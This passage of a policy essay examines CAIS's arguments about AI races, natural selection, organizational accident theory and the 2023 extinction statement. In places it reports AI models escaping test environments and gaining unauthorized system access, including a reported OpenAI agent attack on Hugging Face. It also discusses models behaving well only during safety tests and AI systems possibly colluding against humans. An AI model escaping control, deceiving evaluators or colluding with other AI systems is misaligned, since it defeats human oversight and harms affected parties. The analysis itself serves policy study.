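 since selection needs only a little variation to begin with. In a large population, a few systems might behave worse when unobserved simply by accident, and if testers missed them, they would become more common. But Boudry and Friederich are right that a Darwinian buildup would take many generations, with developers failing to respond at every stage. Whether developers would fail that often is an empirical question, and neither paper answers it.

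Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domestication doesn't guarantee safety. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army might want lethal AI. Companies also understand their models poorly, though farmers improved crops for centuries without knowing about DNA. The situation would change most if AI systems "went feral" and began to copy themselves without human control. They agree with Hendrycks that natural selection could then produce dangerous machines.

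In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Going feral would also require the models to reproduce on their own, but escaping from a test is a step in that direction. Boudry still takes the evolutionary argument seriously. Natural selection is proven to produce selfish creatures, he writes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), so he calls it strange that people neglect this argument in favor of the more common one that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to preserve itself.

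The domestication objection therefore weakens the claim that AI systems will become selfish. It does much less to weaken the claim that competition makes developers less careful, because developers, the breeders in this analogy, are themselves under competitive pressure.

### Competition and developers' promises

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate this pressure with the history of OpenAI. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit that would be free of the need to make money. In 2019 it adopted a "capped-profit" structure to raise capital and keep up with better-funded rivals. Several employees who cared about safety later left and founded Anthropic, which at first focused on safety research but then decided it also had to sell products.

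Anthropic has since provided a more direct test. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, was a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risk. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if its models were about to reach a new level of danger before it had adequate protections. That promise didn't depend on what other companies did.

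Version 3.0 changed this in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". The company argues that the total risk depends on every developer, so if one paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, and it says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It has promised to follow them when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so too. Anthropic kept this explanation in version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026.

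Some disputed that this was a reasonable response to circumstances. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, in *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, described it as the removal of a core safety commitment. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, however, quotes an Anthropic executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

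This is good evidence that competition can weaken a safety commitment, since the company itself gives competition as the reason. But a company that simply wanted more freedom would probably say the same thing, because blaming rivals sounds better than admitting ambition. Anthropic adds that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while less careful companies continue, "has not yet arisen", so the expectation of a race was apparently enough to weaken the commitment. PBS reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said on leaving that the companies were more focused on beating their competitors than on safety.

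The new policy is weaker in some ways but stronger in others. It requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and provides for outside review of such reports. GovAI also notes that 11 other companies adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and that these helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. Companies copy each other's safety practices as well as their products, so the process Hendrycks describes can also spread good practices. But Anthropic dropped the most demanding part of its original policy, the unconditional promise to pause.

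Anthropic changed its own policy because it expected caution to put it at a disadvantage. This isn't natural selection in the strict sense, in which the market would have eliminated a cautious Anthropic and left a bolder company in its place. The difference matters to legislators, because a company that would accept a restriction if its competitors did too might welcome a law that bound them all. Anthropic states in its policy that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties oversaw all the relevant developers. Later in 2026 the company also called for an option to slow or pause frontier development, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

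### The remedies in the selection paper

Although the selection paper presents competition as the problem, its Section 4, on remedies, devotes about eight pages to the design of AI systems, including better training goals, an artificial conscience and tools for inspecting a model's inner workings. It devotes about five pages to institutions, and only about one of those covers regulation.

The part on institutions begins with what Hendrycks calls goal subordination. Giving every AI a good goal doesn't guarantee a good result, because agents can interfere with one another. In 2010, one part of the US government was urging people to eat more cheese while another was urging them to eat less saturated fat. Individually sensible choices can also add up to something nobody wants, as when each fisher takes a few more fish and the stock collapses. This is a good explanation of why making each AI safe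 might not be enough, but it doesn't include a remedy or a call for action.

The most original proposal is an "AI Leviathan", named after Thomas Hobbes's image of a state strong enough to keep the peace. Early human groups often banded together against bullies. Hendrycks suggests that many AI systems, with human help, could similarly cooperate to stop any one system from seizing power. Developers would have to build the technical means for AI systems with different goals to work together openly.

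Hendrycks acknowledges that the Leviathan fails if one AI is stronger than all the others combined, and that it would be catastrophic if the AI systems joined forces against humans. To prevent that, people would have to make themselves useful to the AI systems, perhaps by designing the systems so that they couldn't function properly without human wellbeing. He expects that evolutionary pressure would eventually produce systems that get around this safeguard. A legislature could fund research on the Leviathan but couldn't create one by law.

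Hendrycks discusses regulation last. He recommends treating AI like aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration approves the design of a new aircraft before it enters service. He wants the rules in place before a disaster, and he calls for treaties like those on nuclear and chemical weapons. He also returns to forecasting and cyberdefense, the two examples of systemic safety from the 2021 paper. He doesn't say which AI systems would need approval, what standard they would have to meet or who would decide.

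In the aviation comparison, certifying an aircraft design means checking a particular product before anyone uses it. So when Hendrycks turns from a theory about whole populations of AI systems to a law that a legislature could pass, he chooses something close to a rule on individual models. Like the model rules in the *Overview*, this choice came before SB 1047, so political compromise over the bill can't explain it.

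His conclusion offers three practical suggestions: support research on AI safety, avoid giving AI systems rights for the next several decades, and persuade companies and countries to cooperate on an unprecedented scale to "extinguish competitive pressures". A legislature could easily carry out the first two, but it could not carry out the third alone, and the third deals most directly with the cause of the problem.

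### The six remedies for a race

In the more practical *Overview*, Hendrycks and colleagues propose six remedies for the AI race, with a paragraph on each. The table also includes the two institutional proposals from the selection paper.

| Proposal | Who would have to act | Could a legislature enact it? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of AI systems, as for aircraft | A regulator and AI developers | Yes, after choosing a standard and deciding which systems it covers |
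| AI Leviathan | Developers and the AI systems themselves | No, but it could fund research |
| Safety regulation | A legislature and an independent regulator | Yes |
| Data documentation | Developers | Yes |
| Human oversight of AI decisions | Companies, agencies and armed forces that use AI | Yes at home, but not for rival armies |
| AI for cyberdefense | Researchers, companies and security agencies | It could fund the work or require some protections |
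| International coordination | National governments | Not alone, though it could put an agreement into domestic law |
| Public control of general-purpose AI | One or more national governments | A national legislature could begin it, but a joint project would need other countries |

Safety regulation is the broadest of the proposals a legislature could adopt. Hendrycks and colleagues want it to favor companies with higher safety standards over those with more money and better lawyers. They also want regulators to have their own expert staff rather than rely on the companies they oversee. These principles are useful and address a common worry that large companies will shape the rules to keep out small ones, but they don't tell a regulator what to require.

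A data documentation rule would require companies to report where their training data came from, how they collected it and what they used it for. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that careless use of hateful or personal data contributes to the frenzied pace of development. Such a rule would be easy to write and might slow companies down a little, but it seems unlikely to do much to prevent extinction.

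Human oversight is more clearly relevant, since it could stop a machine from making an irreversible mistake, but competition tends to remove such safeguards. In the *Overview*'s story about automated warfare, military leaders insist for years on keeping a human in the loop, then drop the requirement because they fear that the enemy is faster. A domestic law could hold companies to the requirement, but for armies it would have to be part of an agreement that rivals could verify.

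Better cyberdefense would limit the damage from a race without changing anybody's reasons for racing, although fewer successful attacks might mean fewer dangerous crises between states.

International coordination and public control would do the most to change those reasons. Coordination would let countries maintain high standards with less fear that others would undercut them, and a shared public project would remove some of the incentive to compete. Hendrycks and colleagues add that the most effective agreements would have strong verification and enforcement. They don't explain how inspectors would verify compliance, what would happen to a country that cheated, or how a government would take control of a privately owned industry.

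### Why the remedies are thin

Both papers describe in detail how competition could defeat good intentions, but they cover the laws and treaties needed to prevent this in only a few paragraphs. This is partly because both are introductions for a wide audience, and readers don't expect detailed legal proposals in an introduction. Their authors are also mainly technical researchers, so the technical proposals are more detailed.

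The theory also makes remedies hard to find. If competition erodes any safeguard that puts its user at a disadvantage, a useful remedy has to cover all the serious competitors. That leaves large measures such as treaties and public ownership, which are easy to name but very difficult to design. Smaller measures are easier to design, but the theory predicts that someone they don't cover will undo them. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar admission, which suggests that the lack of detail isn't peculiar to CAIS.

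In an appendix table of things that evolve, Hendrycks notes that regulations can influence the fitness of a car design, because a manufacturer can't sell many cars that break the law. The entry for AI agents doesn't mention regulation, but the same logic applies. If a law kept dangerous models off the market, or made their developers pay for the harm, those models would spread less. Selection would continue but favor different models. On this view, a rule on individual models can be a structural remedy if it covers enough of the market.

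Such a rule would select for whatever officials could measure. Hendrycks gives the example of Volkswagen, which installed software that reduced its cars' emissions during official tests and let them pollute more on the road. The government meant to reward clean cars but rewarded cars that passed the test. A capable AI might similarly learn to recognize a safety test and behave well only during the test. A law that relied only on testing finished models could therefore make deceptive models more common. This is one reason to also inspect how a model works and how its developer operates.

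## How organizations cause accidents

Hendrycks and colleagues cite accidents besides Chernobyl to separate organizational risks from the AI race. In April 1979 a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax, killing at least 66 people. Investigators blamed poor maintenance and a failure of procedure. The Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986, when the space race was largely over. In a smaller accident at OpenAI, researchers were training a system to write helpful, uplifting responses when they mistakenly flipped a sign while cleaning up code. Training then rewarded what it should have discouraged, and overnight the system began producing hate-filled and sexually explicit text.

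These cases are good evidence that accidents would continue even if the AI race ended, but weaker evidence that organizations fail without any outside pressure. Although NASA had no close rival in 1986, it was trying to keep up its pace of launches, which Hendrycks and colleagues say took priority over safety. An AI company without competitors would still face pressure from deadlines and investors.

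### Normal accidents

The theory behind this category comes largely from the sociologist Charles Perrow. His *Normal Accidents* (1984) opens with someone missing a job interview after a series of small failures. The coffee pot cracks, the car keys are locked inside, the neighbor's car won't start, and a bus strike removes the last way of getting there. Each failure is trivial and had a backup, but the failures interact. Perrow attributes the missed interview to the structure of the whole system.

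Perrow thinks two properties make a system prone to such accidents. One is complexity, which lets parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. The other is tight coupling, which means one failure leads quickly to the next, with little time to step in. When a system has both, accidents are "normal", meaning they will happen eventually, however well people run it.

His inspiration was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American reactors, describes the sequence in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. At about 4 a.m., the pumps that sent water to the steam generators stopped, so the generators could no longer carry heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, and the pressure in its cooling system rose. A relief valve opened to let the pressure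 out, as it should have, but then stuck open. Instruments in the control room indicated that the valve had closed, so the operators didn't know that cooling water was escaping as steam.

No instrument measured the water level around the reactor core, because in normal operation the vessel was always full. The operators relied instead on the level in a connected tank. That tank seemed about to fill completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling water. They also switched off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate. The core then overheated and partly melted.

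The steam generators' backup water supply should have helped at the start, but closed valves blocked both of its lines, according to the NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979). Hendrycks and colleagues add that a yellow maintenance tag covered the lights that would have shown a valve was closed.

The accident fits Perrow's theory well because the operators' decisions made sense given what their instruments showed. It also fits a more hopeful theory, since a reliable indicator on one valve might have prevented the meltdown. The accident did not become a public disaster. The NRC estimates that the two million people nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, roughly a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

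Hendrycks and colleagues similarly argue that AI developers should concentrate on keeping small accidents from growing into catastrophes. Developers can't expect to eliminate accidents, because they understand deep learning systems much less well than engineers understand reactors.

### Whether good organization is enough

Some organizations, which researchers call high-reliability organizations, run dangerous, complex systems for years with very few serious accidents. *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) draws on field research in air traffic control, on Navy aircraft carriers and at a California electricity company with a nuclear plant. All three were much more reliable than theories of organization predicted. *High reliability organizations* (2019), a summary of this research, lists some of their habits, such as letting the people closest to a danger act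 on it, learning from near-misses and practicing for imagined failures.

*Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009), a reply to one of Perrow's commentaries, reports his view that normal accidents are inevitable whether or not an organization follows high-reliability practices. The dispute is hard to settle because a plant with a perfect record may be well run or may just not have had its accident yet. Perrow and the high-reliability school also disagree about backups. The high-reliability school recommends them, but they make a system more complicated, and workers may be less careful if they think something else will catch their mistakes.

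*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2015) objects that both schools confuse reliability with safety. An AI model that carries out every request correctly is reliable, but it isn't safe if some of the requests come from terrorists.

Lessons from aircraft carriers may also be of limited use to AI companies. Bourrier (2011) points out that the original high-reliability organizations were strictly required not to fail, and that researchers later extended the term to almost any risky organization. AI companies, by contrast, release products that they know make mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues note that these companies' habits may come from startups that "move fast and break things".

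Hendrycks and colleagues draw on both schools. They accept that accidents are inevitable but believe that a well-run organization can avoid catastrophes, though they warn that high-reliability practices are not a complete solution. Perrow was more pessimistic and thought society might have to radically redesign some technologies or give them up. If the high-reliability school is right about AI, the law should mainly try to improve how developers are run. If Perrow is right, even a well-run developer will eventually have a serious accident, and the law should limit how dangerous its systems can be. Perrow's view therefore supports rules on models whether or not developers are racing each other.

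### Safety culture, layers of defense and safetywashing

In an organization with a strong safety culture, members treat safety as one of their goals rather than a constraint on their work. They take personal responsibility for it and can raise concerns without fear of punishment. Rules alone don't produce such a culture. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Bruce Blair, a former nuclear launch officer, who disclosed that before 1977 the US Air Force had set the codes for the required locks on its intercontinental missiles to "00000000", which made the locks almost useless.

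Since any one safeguard can fail, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend using several. They borrow the Swiss cheese model, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and a danger gets through only where the holes line up. For AI, the safeguards might include information security, testers who try to make the model misbehave, and software that flags unusual behavior.

Suppose each of three safeguards misses one attack in ten. If their misses are independent, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. If they all miss the same attacks, one in ten gets through, and the second and third add nothing. At Three Mile Island, the operators were supposed to be a separate safeguard, but they depended on the instruments that had misled them. A weak safety culture can have a similar effect, because a company in a hurry may neglect all its safeguards at once.

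Organizations can also mislead outsiders by exaggerating their commitment to safety or the effectiveness of their safety work, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "safetywashing." A company might advertise its dedication to safety while employing very few people who reduce the risk, or present an advance in capability as an advance in safety. Better reasoning, for instance, can make a model's answers agree more closely with human values, but it also makes the model more capable of harm. Hendrycks and colleagues propose measuring both safety and capability, and counting a method as progress only if it improves safety relative to capability. This would expose some false claims, though it requires measures of safety that a company can't easily game.

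### The overruled chief risk officer

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate a weak safety culture with a fictional company that employs a chief risk officer only because regulations require one. Before the company trains a new model, the officer warns that the company's protections against hackers are too weak for a much more capable system. The other executives disagree. One points out that competitors have done much less, and the officer reluctantly signs off.

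A few months after the release, an inexperienced hacker uses the model to get further into a large bank's network than anyone had before. The company fixes that weakness. When the officer asks for a delay before the next, larger model, the chief executive replies that the last one turned out fine. The officer resigns but has signed an agreement not to criticize the company, so the public learns nothing. A more agreeable successor approves the plan, and terrorists use the new model to steal nuclear and biological secrets from government systems.

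The company appears to follow its procedures throughout. It has a risk officer, consults that officer and gets a signature. The paper's proposal for the role would not have changed much, because the officer would review important decisions carefully but would not have a veto.

Two of the paper's other proposals would have done more in the story. The first is an affirmative safety case, which requires evidence of safety before training begins. The officer's colleagues would then have had to show that the model was safe, rather than the officer having to persuade them that it was dangerous. The second is an internal audit team that reports directly to the board. The team could have told the directors that the company's protections had already failed once.

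### What a law can check

Hendrycks and colleagues address most of their organizational measures to companies, but a legislature could require many of them. The table lists the main ones, what an inspector could verify for each, and how each could still fail.

| Measure | What an inspector could verify | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| External red teams (outsiders who look for dangerous behavior) | That a team tested the system before release | The company gives it too little time or access |
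| Affirmative safety case before training | That the company wrote one in time | The argument is weak and nobody notices |
| Staged release | Who had access at each stage | A flaw takes years to appear |
| Chief risk officer | That the post exists and the officer reviews major decisions | Other executives overrule the officer |
| Internal audit reporting to the board | The reporting line and the reports | The board ignores them |
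| Security against state attackers | The results of outside security audits | A skilled attacker finds another way in |
| At least 30 percent of research scientists on safety | The number of staff | The company relabels other research as safety |

For each measure in the table, an inspector can more easily confirm that it exists than that it works. The 30 percent figure is the easiest to check and probably the easiest to safetywash. Hendrycks and colleagues offer it as a rough minimum after noting that researchers were publishing fifty papers on general capabilities for every one on safety.

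A law can make a bad safety culture harder to hide, even though it can't order employees to care about safety. After Three Mile Island, the NRC expanded a program that now assigns at least two full-time inspectors to every American nuclear plant. It also began to publish periodic findings on how well managers were performing. SB 1047 had milder provisions of this kind, including outside audits and whistleblower protections, and some later laws also require audits.

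In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from testing and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to California's complaint against OpenAI (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta sued in November and blamed an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. But the suit would force OpenAI to adopt measures a court can check, namely monitoring systems and secure testing environments (Engadget, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

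### Outside evaluators inside the companies

AI companies had already adopted some of these measures voluntarily. OpenAI says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) looked beyond individual products in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models.

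In the newest arrangement, made in October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, company computers, office space and access to internal systems similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories, which METR may publicly dispute. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

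Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. METR may have similar access, but it doesn't have the same authority, because bank examiners and nuclear inspectors work for a regulator, while Anthropic chose METR. METR has some financial independence. It accepts no payment for its work, although companies give it access and free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

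A developer's right to redact can keep important evidence out of published research. In November METR published a separate study of how quickly Anthropic was improving its models, which it had begun before the embedded program. METR said that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons come from competition, so the race also limits what the public can learn about how a developer is run.

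OpenAI's terms are narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but the agreements it announced in November with four organizations fall well short of that. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

- **Apollo Research** has a team of six for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.
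- **METR** will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward. OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than METR had proposed.
- **Transluce** has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **Goodfire** will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

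None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on an approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI responded that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

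Those limits matter most for organizational risk, because an evaluator can learn a lot about a model by testing it but needs to talk to employees to find out whether managers ignored a warning. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

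## The 2023 statement on extinction risk

On May 30, 2023, CAIS published a 22-word statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Hendrycks had already released his selection paper, and the *Overview* followed a few weeks later. The organizers therefore had a detailed account of AI races to draw on, but the statement includes none of it.

### Who signed

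In the New York Times report *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) counted more than 350 signatories from the AI field, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Roose noted how odd it was for industry leaders to warn about a technology that many of them were "furiously racing" to build. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, also signed. A few months earlier, the company's chief executive had launched its AI search engine with the words "A race starts today", which The Boston Globe quoted.

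Many signatories did not run AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, both signed, and Hinton had left Google that month to speak more freely. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists standard textbook authors, professors at Chinese universities, and specialists in pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. It notes that no leaders from Meta had signed.

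The environmentalist Bill McKibben signed the statement despite the risk of drawing attention away from climate change. He told Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, that the world had ignored climate warnings 35 years earlier and that he hoped it would deal with one of these challenges in time.

### What the sentence leaves out

The statement ranks the risk of extinction from AI among the world's problems, but it doesn't specify what would cause extinction, whether engineers, companies or governments should reduce the risk, or how. People can sign it whether they expect extinction to come from a badly designed AI or from a race in which each company acts for understandable reasons. A chief executive who thought the world would be safest if his own company won the race could also sign it.

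The statement's comparisons to nuclear war and pandemics don't establish what causes the risk from AI or how to reduce it. The comparison to nuclear war suggests rivalry between states, which have used treaties to reduce the danger of nuclear war. A pandemic can begin without any rivalry, and governments prepare for one by watching for outbreaks and stockpiling medicine.

CAIS left these things out on purpose. Hendrycks told Roose that the statement was short so that it could unite experts who disagreed about the specific risks or the steps to prevent them. He said a menu of 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message. He told Fortune that people might object to small details in a longer text, and that he hoped the statement would prompt more thought about policy.

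The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives two further aims, which were to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed such worries only in private.

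A company in a race that believes its rivals see no danger will expect them to exploit any delay, but if it knows they are worried, it has at least a reason to propose a joint slowdown. Signing a statement of concern, however, does little to remove the distrust that drives the military leaders in the *Overview*'s example.

### The race in that month's newsletter

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) continued to present its analysis of the AI race after the statement. *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, published the following week, opens with the signatories and then discusses competitive pressures. It compares AI development to other collective action problems, such as climate change, traffic jams and overfishing. It then summarizes the selection argument, using the algorithms that choose social media posts as an example. Companies kept the versions that held people's attention longest, so the algorithms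 became more addictive.

The newsletter also includes a counterargument from the researcher Katja Grace, who imagined in an essay for TIME a crowd standing on thin ice, with silver and gold on the far shore. Anyone who sprints for the treasure may break the ice and drown, so even a completely selfish person should walk carefully. If AI development is like this, companies that race are misjudging their own interests. The newsletter accordingly calls some of the pressures "imaginary" and others, such as natural selection, unavoidable.

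A public warning from the most respected people in the field, like the 2023 statement, is a sensible remedy if the race is mostly a mistake, because a company that understood the danger would slow down for its own sake. But if a company that held back would lose its place in the market, the warning changes very little without a rule or an agreement. The newsletter's examples suggest that warnings alone have little effect. In one, Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, cautioned against scrambling to put language models into everything, and within days OpenAI released plugins that let ChatGPT send emails and make purchases.

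CAIS also mentioned a structural remedy in the press release. Hendrycks said that reducing the risk would take global action and as much effort as countries had put into cooperating on the risk of nuclear war. CAIS also noted that J. Robert Oppenheimer had called for international coordination after the atomic bomb. Journalists and lawmakers could therefore find the structural reading if they read the release as well as the one-sentence statement.

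Several critics read the statement as a warning about rogue AI. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar, AI researchers in Montreal, objected to what they saw as its focus on a rogue superintelligence. The linguist Emily Bender wrote that people should worry about the real harms corporations were doing and not about Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films. The statement doesn't mention rogue AI, which is only one of CAIS's four categories of risk. But it gives an outcome without a cause, so readers supply one, and films have made rogue AI a familiar choice.

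Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* According to its subtitle, the greatest risks of a technology have come from the people who control it. This is fairly close to the view in CAIS's own papers, where companies and armies make the dangerous decisions. Lazar and colleagues disagreed with CAIS over priorities. They reserved the term "global priorities" for the most important and urgent problems humanity faces, and doubted that extinction from AI was one of them.

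### Did it distract from present harms?

Meyer complained that the statement drew attention away from demonstrable risks, such as propaganda and bias, to possible long-term ones. The journal *Nature* made a similar complaint in an editorial that summer, urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price asked why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

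The complaint makes one claim about individuals and another about institutions, and the evidence is against the first. Hoes and Gilardi found that stories about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). According to the same review, this leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. An agency with ten investigators can't assign all of them to both problems, however concerned its staff are about each.

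*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues against the institutional version of the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms by creating hype. A critic who makes this claim has to show that the talk caused the hype and that the hype then drew attention away from those harms. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. The paper concedes that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could well distract from current harms, but this puts the blame on what they do about regulation, whichever risk they talk about.

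CAIS replied mainly by denying that anyone had to choose. The press release calls it crucial to address the harms that people already suffer, and Hendrycks named misinformation and malicious use among the immediate risks. Within about a week CAIS also put out a one-page paper, the Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*. It endorses three proposals that others had made for present harms:

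- **Legal liability.** The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, wanted to stop developers of general-purpose AI from using a standard disclaimer to pass all responsibility to their customers. CAIS added that liability would make companies treat safety as a priority from the start.
- **Scrutiny of development.** AI Now also wanted regulators to examine data and design choices, and not only finished applications. CAIS thought that oversight of training data could reduce bias and also slow "the dangerous pace of AI capabilities research".
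- **Human oversight.** The European Union's proposed AI Act would have people able to override high-risk systems. CAIS thought this could catch biased decisions as well as hazardous systems.

This is a better reply than saying that both kinds of risk matter, because it identifies laws that would address both. It also connects the statement to the structural analysis, since the *Overview* lists rules on training data and human oversight among the remedies for the AI race, and liability would change what every developer has to pay for. None of the three proposals needs a compute threshold.

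The reply is weaker as a defense of the signatories, because they signed the statement and not the policy paper. Signing the statement did not require Altman to accept liability for anything.

### Did it help the companies?

The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. Meyer thought the lack of detail was "no doubt a big draw" for Altman and Amodei, since the sentence made their technology sound powerful and didn't limit what they could do next. Sarah Myers West of AI Now had made a related criticism of a Senate hearing earlier that month. She told The Verge that industry figures talked about hypothetical future systems to postpone accountability, and she feared a licensing system would become a checkbox exercise.

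Meyer's point about incentives is sound. Signing required almost nothing of the companies, so their signatures are weak evidence of what they were prepared to give up. This doesn't show that the executives were insincere, and the marketing explanation fits Hinton very poorly, since he had just left his job. Altman had also gone further than the statement. A week earlier, he and two colleagues had proposed cooperation among the leading developers and an international body modeled on the one that oversees nuclear energy. He also supported licenses for makers of the largest models. Critics such as West distrusted licensing as well, so a more detailed statement might have changed the argument without ending it.

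The statement also helped the critics, because a chief executive who has publicly ranked his company's product with nuclear war can't easily tell a legislature that the risk is imaginary. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the three chief executives have since become more specific, and that each published similar regulatory proposals in 2026.

### A statement with a remedy

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), another nonprofit concerned with AI risk, published a different kind of statement, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support.

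FLI had also organized an open letter in March 2023 that asked for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Unlike CAIS's sentence, that letter blamed an "out-of-control" race.

| Statement | Cause | Remedy | Heads of the leading AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI, March 2023 | A race to build more powerful AI | A pause of at least six months | Few signatures from the leading labs |
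| CAIS, May 2023 | None | None | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| FLI, October 2025 | None in the statement, though its preamble mentions a "rush" | A conditional prohibition | None at its launch |

The 2025 statement attracted a wider range of signatories than the 2023 one. Hinton and Bengio signed again, joined by Prince Harry, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 signatures soon after the launch, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) later listed 134,015. These totals are weak evidence of expert opinion because FLI collected signatures from the general public.

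Max Tegmark, FLI's president, wrote to the chief executives of all the major American developers but didn't expect them to sign. He told the Associated Press that they were "so stuck in this race to the bottom" that they felt unable to stop, according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* argued that Hassabis, Amodei and Elon Musk had all said either that they would slow down if they could or that they wished for more time, so signing would commit them to little beyond what they had already said.

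A proposed remedy seems to deter executives from signing more than a mention of competition does, though three statements are too few to prove much, and they differ in their organizers and dates as well as their wording. Altman had criticized the pause letter for lacking technical detail about where a pause was needed. Blaming a race does a company little harm, and Anthropic later blamed one in its own safety policy. CAIS could perhaps have mentioned competition in 2023 and kept most of its prominent signatories.

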